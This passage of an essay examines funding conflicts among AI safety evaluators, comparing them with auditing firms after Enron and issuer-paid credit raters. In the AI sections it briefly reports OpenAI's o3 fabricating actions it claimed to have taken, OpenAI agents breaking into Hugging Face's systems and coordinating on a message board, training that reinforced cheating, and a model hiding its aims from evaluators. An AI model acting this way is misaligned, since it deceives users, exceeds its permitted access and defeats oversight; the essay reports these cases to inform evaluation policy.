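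One of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and writes standards for AI systems. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer supports AVERI because audits can check whether companies comply with those standards. AVERI endorsed the bill that became Illinois's audit law. It sells no audits, so it gains much less from such a law than a commercial auditor would, but the insurer could gain from wider auditing. There is no sign that the insurer influenced AVERI's position, which follows from Brundage's purpose in founding AVERI.

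### Non-profits that charge developers

FAR.AI takes the opposite view to METR. On its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, it explains that it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical because free work would subsidise private companies. Donors give to a charity to benefit the public, and a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to pay for advice.

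FAR.AI limits this dependence by capping money from for-profit developers, and from charities acting for them, at 10 percent of its yearly revenue. If it raised $9 million elsewhere, developers could pay it up to $1 million, and losing all of that money would hurt FAR.AI but not close it. To take another $1 million from developers, it would first have to raise another $9 million elsewhere. The cap therefore protects FAR.AI only while philanthropists or other customers keep funding it, and an organisation that adopted the cap could not use developers' fees to replace grants.

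Under the policy, FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish insights that are not confidential, and it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this. But it signs non-disclosure agreements and often cannot comment on its tests of unreleased models. It promises never to give up its freedom to comment on publicly available models.

SecureBio decides case by case whether to ask the company to cover the cost of the test or to accept no funding. It promises to disclose in every public report whether it received money, and never to accept money that depends on the results. These promises address the crudest form of influence, but they cannot remove the hope of another contract, and SecureBio has other things to sell to developers besides tests.

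Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio had begun licensing its evaluations to several of the leading developers, which they called a "more durable model". SecureBio had also delivered training datasets, and lists of dangerous biological topics that developers use to remove material from a model's training data. Several leading models were built with them, which SecureBio regards as one of its main achievements of 2025. This work may well have made those models safer, but if SecureBio later tests one of them for dangerous biological knowledge, it will partly be testing how well its own lists worked. This self-review threat would remain even if the developer paid nothing for the test.

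SecureBio's income is at least varied. Mueller and Donoughe also list a multi-year grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, a research contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a share in a contract with the European AI Office. They also mention several grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the developers' Frontier Model Forum.

SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* announced the largest sum, $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation to detect new pathogens faster. The foundation is a charity, but most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, whose models SecureBio evaluates. SecureBio may spend the grant only on detection. The evaluation team has separate leaders, budgets and deliverables, and the grant places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish.

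This separation is much better than none, because an evaluator on the AI team would not lose salary if the foundation took offence. But both teams belong to the same organisation, and its leaders would probably like the grant renewed. The accountants' code treats a firm as a single unit for this reason. A good test of the arrangement would be whether SecureBio publishes severe findings about OpenAI's models while waiting for the foundation's next decision.

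Transluce is harder to classify because it takes donations and also earns income. In an appeal from about December 2025, it set a target of $11 million for the year, including $2 million through the donation site Manifund. It earned about 20 percent of its funding and wanted donors to support it while it grew those earnings "into a sustainable business". It also asked for long-term donations so that it could put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflicted with it.

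The appeal does not break down those earnings by customer, but it mentions contract work for the European AI Office. It also names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab among more than 25 organisations that have used Docent, Transluce's software for analysing what agents do. Anthropic used it in safety tests of Claude 4 before release. Transluce has also published an embarrassing result about a developer, OpenAI. When it tested OpenAI's o3 model before release, it found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. Transluce says its report got more views on social media than the official o3 release. OpenAI is not on Transluce's list of Docent users, so the case does not show how Transluce would treat a developer that uses Docent.

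Research groups outside this table have a similar mix of income. Epoch AI, for example, gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also has contracts with AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page.

### Public money

A government can pay for evaluations without money from developers or philanthropists. DSIT, the British department responsible for the AI Security Institute, gave the institute a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million for each of the following four years. None of the non-profits in the table has published a commitment of that size and length. Developers cannot change the institute's budget, but a future government could, and inflation will reduce what the flat £60 million buys.

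Even so, the institute takes developers' money for one of its programmes, the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that it created to pay for alignment research elsewhere. Its listed backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, alongside governments and philanthropies. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the same grant as $7.5 million and says the company wants to support research outside the leading developers.

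The institute tests OpenAI's models, and OpenAI is helping to pay for one of the institute's flagship programmes. The risk to the tests looks small, because the £5.6 million goes to outside researchers rather than the institute's testers and is less than a tenth of the institute's budget for one year. If OpenAI withdrew, the institute would have a smaller research fund and would have to make an awkward announcement, but it could keep testing models.

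The government's own aims may matter more. Its announcement of OpenAI's contribution presents alignment research as a way to build public trust in technologies that are already reshaping public services and creating jobs. A department that wants the public to trust and use AI has some reason to prefer reassuring findings, even if it never tells the testers so.

### Companies that test models

Commercial evaluators such as Alice answer to investors as well as customers. Scale AI works with developers and has an evaluation arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab, which helped create a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam.

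Scale AI announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to design tests together. Developers could then have Scale run the tests and choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale says this spares the government the cost of building its own testing facilities and gives developers an efficient way to have their models tested.

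Scale describes the testers in such an arrangement as "independent entities". This means that the tester did not build the model, but it leaves open who owns the testing company and what else it sells to the developer. The developer also chooses whether to share results with the government, so it could share only the good ones. Scale tells developers that they can use what they learn to improve a model's performance before release, which is similar to Hobbhahn's example of a seller of safety tests being drawn into work on capabilities.

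### What developers control without paying

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs access to the developer's models. The developer's power over the evaluator depends on the kind of access. Anyone can pay to use a model that is already on sale, so an evaluator that lost its free tokens could buy more if donors provided the money. But donors cannot buy access to an unreleased model, records of its training or a developer's internal systems.

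In the summer of 2026, for example, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three METR investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board the agents had used to communicate. However, MINT Research reports that the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training and how to address it.

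On the day METR published its findings, OpenAI reported that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that this behaviour was then reinforced. The outside investigators examined what the agents did, but only OpenAI reported on why they had learned to do it. METR may have accepted this limit to finish quickly. Although METR takes no money from OpenAI, it still had to negotiate what it could examine.

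Access also comes with secrecy. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model METR is testing, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also assigns confidentiality levels to its funding and its relationships with developers, and tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. No developer would give METR access without such rules. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest that it could not remove, but readers cannot see all of these relationships, so they have to trust METR to recognise a conflict.

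AVERI and its partners have tried a technical way to reduce one form of this dependence. An evaluator normally sends its questions to a model through the developer's interface, so the developer can read them and might train its next model on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running its own copy of the model, but developers almost never hand over a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In the August trial, AVERI and Google DeepMind used a secure enclave, a sealed environment that encrypts data so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

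Google and AVERI first approved the code that would run inside the enclave. AVERI's questions and the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then entered the enclave in encrypted form, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google could not see the questions, and AVERI could not see the weights.

The trial did not make AVERI independent of Google. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the proof that the enclave was secure. Some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite in a form that AVERI could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the public never saw a score. The trial worked as a demonstration of the method, which would make it much harder for a developer to cheat. But Google still had to agree to take part, and it could decline next time.

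Law could change this. Kahn notes that the European Union's code of practice already calls for developers of models with systemic risks to give external evaluators free access. If developers must provide access, evaluators have less reason to see it as a favour. Such a duty could still leave room for dispute over who gets access and what they may see.

Evaluators' staff can have their own ties to developers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some qualified people come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their shares for a set period. Suppose a researcher leaves a developer with $2 million in shares that she cannot sell for two years, and joins an evaluator that takes no industry money. A report that delayed the developer's next model could cost her more than a year's salary. Her shares would not appear in the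 evaluator's funding policy, and barring people like her would shrink an already small pool of experts.

Koivula and Tlaie also worry about assessors who later take jobs at companies they have evaluated, which is a realistic concern because developers pay more. Brundage told Kahn that audits need "dream teams" drawn from accounting firms, security companies, non-profits and universities, partly because few people have all the necessary skills and developers can outbid auditors for those who do. Such a team might include fewer people hoping to work for a developer, although it would probably still need some who had worked for one.

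### The influence of donors

Evaluators that avoid developers' money often turn to the same few donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded AVERI, SecureBio, and Apollo in its early days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported METR and Apollo. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, gives to METR and AVERI. Halcyon Futures and Sympatico Ventures back AVERI and the Alignment Project. The European AI Office is a customer rather than a donor, with contracts that involve METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

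If one of these payers changed its priorities, several evaluators would lose money at the same time. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support for assessors unpredictable and too small for the system that governments want. METR has done the most to find funding outside this group. One commenter on its 2025 appeal took the Audacious Project's grant as evidence that METR could raise money from people who would not otherwise have funded this field. The commenter advised committed AI safety donors to look for organisations with fewer other sources of funding.

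Donors also influence what their recipients work on, partly through the conditions of a grant. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records $4 million over three years, awarded in November 2024, which SecureBio could use as it saw fit. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million is more than four times as large and may be spent only on disease detection. A donor can therefore make one half of an organisation grow much faster than the other without commenting on any of its findings. Nothing about this is improper, and faster detection could save many lives.

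The donor's legal position can have the same effect. The commenter on METR's appeal observed that many grantmakers fund only or mainly 501(c)(3) organisations, American charities that may do little lobbying. Another type, the 501(c)(4), can lobby much more freely but has fewer potential funders. Research and testing are therefore easier to fund than campaigns for laws based on the results, whatever grantmakers believe would help most.

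METR takes the opposite view of its own donations, which it says have been crucial to its freedom to pursue the most promising research. Both views can be true, because donors choose which organisations and projects to fund, but an organisation with many donors, or with unconditional funding, can then decide for itself what to work on. METR made its claim while asking for more donations, but its broad support makes the claim somewhat more credible. The same claim would be much less credible from an evaluator with two large funders.

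Donors and developers also differ in what they stand to lose. A developer can lose sales or have to delay a release if an evaluator finds that its model is dangerous. A foundation with no shares in AI companies loses nothing from that finding, so it has little reason to want a softer report. But if it gives money because it believes that AI could be catastrophic, it might spend the money on something else after a series of reassuring results. An evaluator that depends on such grants therefore has a reason to keep looking for danger, much as a vendor of monitors does.

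## What happened when auditing firms also sold consulting?

AI evaluators have been selling products for only a few years, so it is too early to know how the arrangement will turn out. Auditing firms have a much longer record. An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they fairly show its finances. Investors who never see the company's books rely on that opinion. In the last decades of the twentieth century, the largest auditing firms also built up a business selling non-audit services, meaning consulting, tax or other work that a firm sells to a company whose accounts it audits.

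### How consulting grew beside the audit

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tightened its rules on auditor independence in November 2000. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* reports that consulting and similar services brought the five largest auditing firms more than $15 billion in the United States in 1999. That was about half of their revenue, up from 13 percent in 1981. Between 1993 and 1999, their consulting revenue grew by 26 percent a year and their audit revenue by 9 percent.

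Almost three quarters of the public companies that the firms audited bought no consulting from them, and only about a fifth of the firms' consulting went to public companies they audited. But the share of audited companies that paid their auditor more for consulting than for the audit had more than tripled in two years, to 4.6 percent. A conflict of interest was most likely at these companies. Opponents of stricter rules argued from figures like the first two that auditors' incentives had hardly changed, but such figures don't show this increase.

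Some firms had also begun using audits to find consulting customers. Witnesses told the SEC about "loss leader" audits, which a firm offers cheaply, or even at a loss, in the hope of selling the company something more profitable later. The American accountants' professional body published a guide, *Make Audits Pay*, which taught auditors to become "business advisers" and described a business adviser as an advocate for the client. The auditor's duty is to the public, so the guide was recommending what the accountants' code now calls an advocacy threat.

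### Why one opinion could cost so much

Companies choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who refuses to approve a company's accounts risks losing the fee. Consulting raised the amount at risk. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year from auditing a company and $3 million from advising it, and the audit partner objects to how the company recorded a large sale. If the finance director moves all the work to a rival, the firm loses $4 million a year.

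A finance director who wants to put pressure on an auditor may not need to dismiss it. An American public company that dismisses its auditor has to report the change, and investors may ask why. Outsiders are unlikely to notice if the company gives next year's computer project to another firm. John Coffee, a law professor, pointed out to the SEC that managers decide how much consulting to buy. Consulting therefore gave managers a way to reward or punish their auditors without attracting attention.

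The auditing firms replied that their reputations were worth more than any client, and that investors could sue them for a bad audit. Coffee thought the threat of lawsuits had become much weaker. In 1994 the Supreme Court had ended private suits for aiding and abetting securities fraud, and a 1995 law had generally made auditors liable only for their own share of the damage, so suing them was less worthwhile.

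The reputation argument has another weakness, because the gains and losses fall on different people. Studies cited by the SEC suggested that income from a big client goes largely to one partner and one office, while a scandal damages everyone in the firm. So a partner might sensibly take a risk that the firm as a whole would refuse.

Consulting work could bias even an honest audit partner. Psychological research presented at the SEC's hearings suggested that people with a stake in a judgement come to see the evidence differently, often without noticing. Some services also create a problem however small the fee is. For example, an auditor who has valued a company's factory is unlikely to question that valuation when auditing the company's accounts later that year.

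### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a Houston energy company, ranked seventh among American corporations by revenue in 2000. It filed for bankruptcy protection on 2 December 2001, according to *Enron* (Anderson, 2003), a chronology prepared for Congress. It had kept large parts of its business off its books, in partnerships and other entities such as LJM, Chewco and Raptor. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms.

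Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, according to a July 2002 report for the U.S. Senate. About $25 million was for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Consulting fees had first exceeded audit fees in 1999. Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, the checks a company makes on its own operations. Enron called the combination "an integrated audit".

Andersen also faced a self-review threat, because it was auditing the results of its own advice. It billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, and about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors. Its auditors then had to judge whether Enron had accounted for those deals properly.

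Andersen's leaders knew Enron was a risky client. In February 2001 they discussed whether to keep it, and the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who was earning money from a partnership that did business with Enron. Fox News (2015) reports that they concluded the risks were manageable and estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. In March, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work.

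Enron's directors told U.S. Senate investigators that they had not known that Bass had been removed, or that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, had visited Enron's headquarters shortly beforehand. The board's audit committee was supposed to make sure that the auditor was independent, but its yearly review consisted of asking Andersen and accepting the answer. None of the committee members the investigators interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen. When a senator asked the committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, whether an auditor had ever admitted to being too close to management, he replied that such auditors "would not last very long".

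One director, Lord Wakeham, worried that Andersen was too close to Enron's managers. Enron was paying Wakeham $6,000 a month for consulting, on top of his pay as a director. Several other directors also had financial ties to the company, so some of the people responsible for the auditor's independence had conflicts of interest themselves.

Berardino denied that the money had made Andersen less vigilant. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported his denial and said Enron paid $100 million a year in consulting fees. That is almost four times the Senate's figure for 2000, and probably comes from the February estimate of what all of Andersen's work for Enron might eventually bring in.

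Andersen's February meeting is good evidence that the firm considered future fees when it decided to keep Enron as a client, but much weaker evidence that consulting changed any particular audit judgement. Nearly half of the income at risk was the audit fee, and a firm that sold nothing else would still have wanted to keep $25 million a year. Andersen's criminal trial, which was about the destruction of Enron documents, did not resolve the matter either. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

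### What American law changed

The SEC tried to address the conflict a year before Enron collapsed. It considered banning auditors from selling any non-audit services to the companies they audited, or only requiring those companies to disclose what they paid. It rejected disclosure alone because telling investors about a conflict does not remove it. The final rule restricted certain services, including bookkeeping and some valuations, and required most public companies to publish what they paid their auditor for the audit, for financial computer systems and for all other services.

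The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, argued that the SEC wanted to separate auditing from most consulting but lacked evidence that consulting compromised auditors. In Cato's view, the SEC instead used fee disclosure to push companies towards separating the two.

The rule took effect in February 2001, but companies could keep buying restricted internal audit services from their auditors until August 2002, eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, if the older rules had allowed the work.

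Congress went further in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* put much of it into effect the following year. The table lists the main provisions alongside the threats they address.

| Provision | What it requires | Main threat addressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned services | An auditor may not sell an audited company bookkeeping, financial computer systems, valuations, internal auditing, management work or several other services | Self-review |
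| Audit-committee approval | Independent directors hire the auditor and approve any other services in advance | Self-interest and intimidation |
| Partner rotation | The lead audit partner must leave the engagement after five years | Familiarity |
| Cooling-off period | A firm may not audit a company if one of its top finance executives worked on that audit for the firm within the past year | Familiarity |
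| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | A new body inspects auditing firms, sets their standards and can punish them | All of them |

Under these rules, Andersen could not have provided Enron's internal audit, and Enron's managers could not have decided alone which consulting to buy from it. However, approval by directors helps only if the directors ask hard questions, which Enron's did not. Sarbanes-Oxley also let auditors keep selling many services to their clients, including most tax advice. It made partners rotate but let the firm keep the client indefinitely. The law reduced the extra income an auditor could lose by disagreeing with a client, but the basic conflict remains because companies still pay their own auditors.

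### Does consulting lead to worse audits?

The disclosure rule gave researchers fee data for many companies. In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson examined whether companies that bought more non-audit services also showed more signs of earnings management, in which managers use accounting choices to reach the profit they want. They took the fees from proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote. The statements were filed between 5 February and 15 June 2001, the first months of the new rule.

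One sign was a small earnings surprise, when a company just meets or narrowly beats the profit analysts had forecast. Any single company may do this honestly, but a large number of such results suggests that some companies are adjusting their figures. The other sign was large discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash it brought in, and they depend partly on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. If a company reports a profit of $100 million and cash of $70 million, its accruals are $30 million. If a statistical model predicts $20 million for a company like it, researchers count the remaining $10 million as discretionary.

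Frankel and colleagues found that companies with higher non-audit fees had more small earnings surprises and larger discretionary accruals, while companies with higher audit fees had fewer such surprises and smaller accruals. They did not find this pattern for other earnings targets.

Investors seem to have disliked the fees too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that shares in companies with unexpectedly high non-audit fees tended to do worse than their peers on the day of disclosure. The researchers called this "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for a greater risk of poor audits, though investors may have been wrong about that risk.

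The main finding is disputed; Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew challenged it in 2003. The underlying difficulty is selection, because companies choose how much consulting to buy, and the ones that buy a lot differ from the ones that buy none. For example, a company that has just taken over two rivals needs help combining their computer systems. Its accruals will also look odd, because it has taken on the rivals' stock and unpaid bills. Compared with a company that has not changed in years, it will have more consulting and stranger accruals, even if both audits were flawless.

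Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as size and growth, but not for managers' intentions. Managers who plan to stretch the rules may look for an accommodating auditor and give that firm plenty of consulting work. The consulting would then accompany the problem without causing it. Careful managers may instead hire the auditor to repair weak controls, which would make consulting look better than it is. A study that found no correlation could therefore have missed a real effect.

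Fees are also a crude measure of an auditor's dependence on a client. Researchers often measure it by non-audit fees as a share of all the fees the client pays the auditor. For Enron in 2000, this share was about 52 percent. A local manufacturer that paid its auditor $25,000 for the audit and $27,000 for advice would have had the same share, although no partner's career would have depended on keeping that client.

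Other measures avoid the accrual model but have their own faults. A going-concern opinion is an auditor's warning that a company may not survive the coming year. Clients don't want one, so a compromised auditor should be reluctant to issue it. But this measure covers only companies in financial trouble, which may have little money for consultants. A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is better evidence that an audit missed something, but it covers only errors that someone later found.

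Sarbanes-Oxley banned companies from buying certain services from their auditors. It also brought in inspections, rotation and stronger audit committees at nearly the same time, so it is hard to credit any later improvement to the ban.

The SEC had expected proof to be hard to find. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, testified that in most of the cases he had seen, nobody could tell whether money had affected the auditor's opinion. The SEC concluded that it had to act on probabilities. It said that asking for proof that each loss of independence leads to a failed audit was like asking for proof that every fire code violation leads to a catastrophic fire.

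This is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it could also justify banning a harmless service, so it has to be weighed against the drawbacks of a ban.

### The case for auditors who also advise

Defenders of the combined firm say the main drawback of separating auditing from consulting is that auditors lose useful knowledge. Consultants who have installed a company's payment system know where errors are likely to enter it, and they can tell the auditors. Jaedicke made a similar argument to U.S. Senate investigators, saying Enron benefited greatly from having Andersen involved every day and helping to design its most complex transactions from the start. Accounting experts who testified were appalled, and one called the integrated audit a "terrible idea".

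The Enron case weakens the argument that consulting improves audits by giving auditors more knowledge of the client, because that knowledge helps only if the auditor is prepared to use it against the client. Andersen learned a great deal about Enron, and its staff discussed their many misgivings about the company's accounting among themselves, but the firm was unwilling to pass them on to Enron's board.

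The argument is stronger for specialists who work on the audit itself. A modern audit needs people who understand tax, valuation and computer systems, and a firm that also sells their time to other companies can afford better ones. The firm doesn't need to advise the companies it audits, because it can sell the specialists' advice to companies it doesn't audit, which the SEC's rules have always allowed. Most of the later debate about breaking up the firms has been over whether auditors would still have ready access to these specialists.

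### Separating audit from consulting

Several of the large firms were already selling their consulting businesses when the SEC wrote its 2000 rule. Ernst & Young, now called EY, had sold its management consultants to the French company Cap Gemini, and KPMG was preparing to list its consulting arm on the stock market. The firms then built new consulting businesses, and two decades later regulators and some of the firms' leaders were again discussing how to separate auditing from consulting.

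Britain chose a partial split after several large companies failed in the 2010s. In 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority complained that firms whose main business was not auditing were carrying out audits, and proposed that the four largest (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) run their audit practices separately from their other businesses. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, published principles for this "operational separation" in July 2020. In October 2024 the FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* announced that all four firms had completed the change.

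Under operational separation, the audit practice stays inside the firm and keeps its brand, but it has its own accounts and a board with a majority of independent outsiders. *What is Operational Separation?*, by CPIA, a British centre that studies audit policy, explains the other requirements. At least 75 percent of the practice's revenue must come from audit and related work. Its partners may not earn anything for selling the firm's other services. When a tax specialist from elsewhere in the firm helps with an audit, the audit practice must pay a market price.

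That last rule makes a loss-leader audit much harder to hide. Before the change, firms did not need to set a formal price for a specialist's help, so consulting could subsidise a cheap audit without anyone noticing. The new accounts suggest that audits can cover their own costs. According to CPIA, independent board members said that some audit practices were doing better than the rest of their firm.

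It is less clear that separation has made audits better. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025) found that British audits had improved since 2018 and welcomed the separation as one of several changes. Umesh (2026) reported a similar but more qualified verdict a year later in *FRC publishes ARAQ 2026, reports audit quality improving but uneven*. But the 2018 baseline is two years before the FRC published its separation principles. Over the same period, the FRC also changed how it supervised firms, and the firms adopted new quality standards.

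CPIA accepts that it is difficult to say which improvements came from separation. Its favourable assessment relies largely on the firms and their independent board members, who are unlikely to call an expensive reform a failure. Some of those board members did warn against overstating their influence.

The arrangement also has little legal backing. The government had planned to give a new regulator power over operational separation, with a reserve power to order a complete split, but it dropped the bill in January 2026. The four firms have voluntarily kept their audit practices separate. Few other countries have copied the model, although *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'* (Jha, 2026) reported in July that Australia was considering a full break-up among other reforms.

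EY came closest to a complete voluntary split. Its plan, Project Everest, would have turned its consulting business and much of its tax practice into a separate public company. Its global chief executive, Carmine Di Sibio, said this would free both halves from conflicts of interest. Bloomberg Law's *EY Cancels Split of Audit, Consulting Units After Talks Fail* (2023) reported that EY's leaders called off the plan on 11 April 2023, after the American firm decided not to take part.

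The dispute was mostly about the tax specialists. The Irish Times' *EY US to embark on €456m cost savings after scuppering break-up plan* (2023) reported that EY's American audit leaders did not want most of the tax partners to leave for the new company. They said losing them would damage the quality of EY's audits and weaken the audit business financially. The first objection repeats the knowledge argument, and the second suggests that the auditors had come to rely on the income from tax work.

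EY still sells both auditing and consulting as a single organisation. In August 2026 it launched a set of "Integrated Solutions" for clients and continued to describe itself as multidisciplinary (EY, 2026). A month later, *EY reports improved audit quality* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the American firm had announced its biggest improvement ever in PCAOB inspection findings. So audits can improve without a split, at least by the inspectors' measure, though it is unknown whether they would have improved more with one.

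### What carries over to AI evaluators

Losing a whole relationship over one finding is at least as serious a risk for AI evaluators as it is for auditing firms. Only a handful of developers train the most capable models. If one of them paid an evaluator for tests and also subscribed to its monitor, a harsh report could put both payments at risk, along with early access to the next model. A small evaluator would find that loss much harder to absorb than a large auditing firm would. Like the finance director, the developer could also act quietly, by letting its software subscription lapse without explaining why.

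A company that sells AI monitors might also use loss leaders, testing a developer's model for very little in the hope of selling the developer a monitor afterwards. Credit raters, which developed side businesses, faced a similar temptation. The AI counterpart of the integrated audit is an evaluator that helps to design a model's safeguards and then tests them, which puts it in the position Andersen was in with the Raptors. SecureBio is already in a mild version of this position, because developers have used its lists of dangerous topics to filter training data.

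The direction of the bias may differ for firms that sell oversight products, however. Andersen had no product that investors would have bought more of if Enron's accounts had looked bad. A vendor of monitors gains from alarming results if it sells to companies other than the developer it is testing. The auditors' history is therefore a better guide to cases where the assessed company is also the customer than to cases where the customers are banks and software firms worried about their AI agents.

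Audits are also compulsory for public companies, so Enron could have replaced Andersen only with another auditor. In most places, an AI developer can still refuse to have its model tested or allow only the tests it likes, and Illinois's yearly audits do not begin until 2028. An AI evaluator therefore has less bargaining power than Andersen had, even before it sells oversight products.

Auditors also work to settled standards. An auditor who objects to an entry can point to an accounting rule, and a PCAOB inspector can later check the same files to see whether the audit was sound. AI evaluators have no agreed standard, so two competent evaluators can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was scheming or confused. An evaluator can therefore lean towards its client's view while staying within the range of reasonable opinion, and an inspector would struggle to show that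 it had been biased.

Finally, investors can sue an auditor over a bad audit. Coffee's testimony shows that this threat can weaken, but AI evaluators do not yet face anything as well developed. If an evaluator passed a model that later did serious damage, the victims might struggle to prove that the evaluator owed them anything, or might never learn that it had missed something. Enron ran out of money, which exposed its accounts within a year of Andersen's decision to keep it as a client. No similar pressure would expose a model that had hidden its aims from an evaluator.

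## What happened when credit raters were paid by the companies they rated?

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Like an audit opinion, it serves investors who cannot examine the borrower themselves, and the borrower usually pays for it. Bias is easier to study in ratings than in audits because borrowers either repay or default, so researchers can check later whether the ratings were right.

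The best-known raters are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. On the most common scale, AAA is the safest grade, followed by AA, A, BBB and so on down to D, for debt already in default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into smaller steps called notches. One notch can matter a great deal because laws and contracts refer to ratings. In India, for example, mutual funds may not buy debt rated below BBB-. A company at BB+, one notch lower, therefore has much more to gain from a slightly higher rating than a company at BBB+.

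### From subscriptions to issuers' fees

Credit raters once made their money by selling subscriptions to investors. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and other bodies that sell bonds, in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. Ratings are hard to sell to investors because a subscriber can pass them on to people who have not paid. Issuers are more willing to pay because many investors will not buy an unrated bond. Once an issuer has paid, everyone else can see the rating for free.

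The four-year gap made it possible to compare the two arrangements. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) examines corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P did to the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

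S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had adopted a new rating method in 1974, other bonds' ratings would probably have changed too.

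The comparison does not show which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying, since investors who own a bond want a high rating but those hoping to buy it cheaply want a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which ratings leaned towards the positions of the raters' clients, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

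Having companies pay for their own ratings may even have a benefit. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which investors pay for information about a company's underlying condition, which helps them trade. Companies pay for ratings that also reflect how hard their managers are working, which gives the managers a reason to work harder. An AI developer might similarly commission a test that gives it credit for fixing a model's faults, whereas a bank choosing between models only needs to know which one is safer.

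### Raters that also sold advice

Raters also sell other services, including advice on managing risk and restructuring debt. In 2014 Moody's earned $2.4 billion from ratings and $1.1 billion from the division that sells such services, although some of that division's customers were investors rather than issuers. Since 2001, American companies have had to publish what they pay their auditors for non-audit work, but there was no similar rule for raters. India's securities regulator introduced one in May 2010, requiring raters to disclose which issuers bought other services from them and what share of each issuer's payments went on those services.

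*Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used these disclosures to study 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015. Only 473 of them bought other services from a rater. The buyers' ratings were about three notches higher than those of other companies in the same industries, but this is weak evidence of bias because large and profitable companies were more likely to buy.

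Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that different raters gave the same company in the same year. Suppose CRISIL, which S&P's parent company controls, sells risk advice to a steelmaker and rates it A+. ICRA, which is half owned by Moody's, sells the steelmaker nothing and rates it A. Both raters are judging the same company, so its debts and prospects cannot explain the difference. The study also adjusted for some raters being more generous to all companies.

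On average, raters that sold a company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than raters that did not. The gap was about one notch for companies that had at least one rating just short of an important threshold and whose raters disagreed. Baghai and Becker advise caution about the one-notch figure, because they selected those companies partly by rating. Companies that paid more for other services also tended to receive higher ratings.

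Among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services were about one percentage point more likely to default in the following year, a large difference given the average default rate of 3.8 percent. This is evidence against the idea that the higher ratings were right because the rater had learned something reassuring while giving advice. Defenders of auditing firms with consulting arms make a similar argument. For companies rated below BBB-, the gap in default rates was 12 points, but this figure is very imprecise because fewer than 50 of the 6,597 records in that group involved a purchase.

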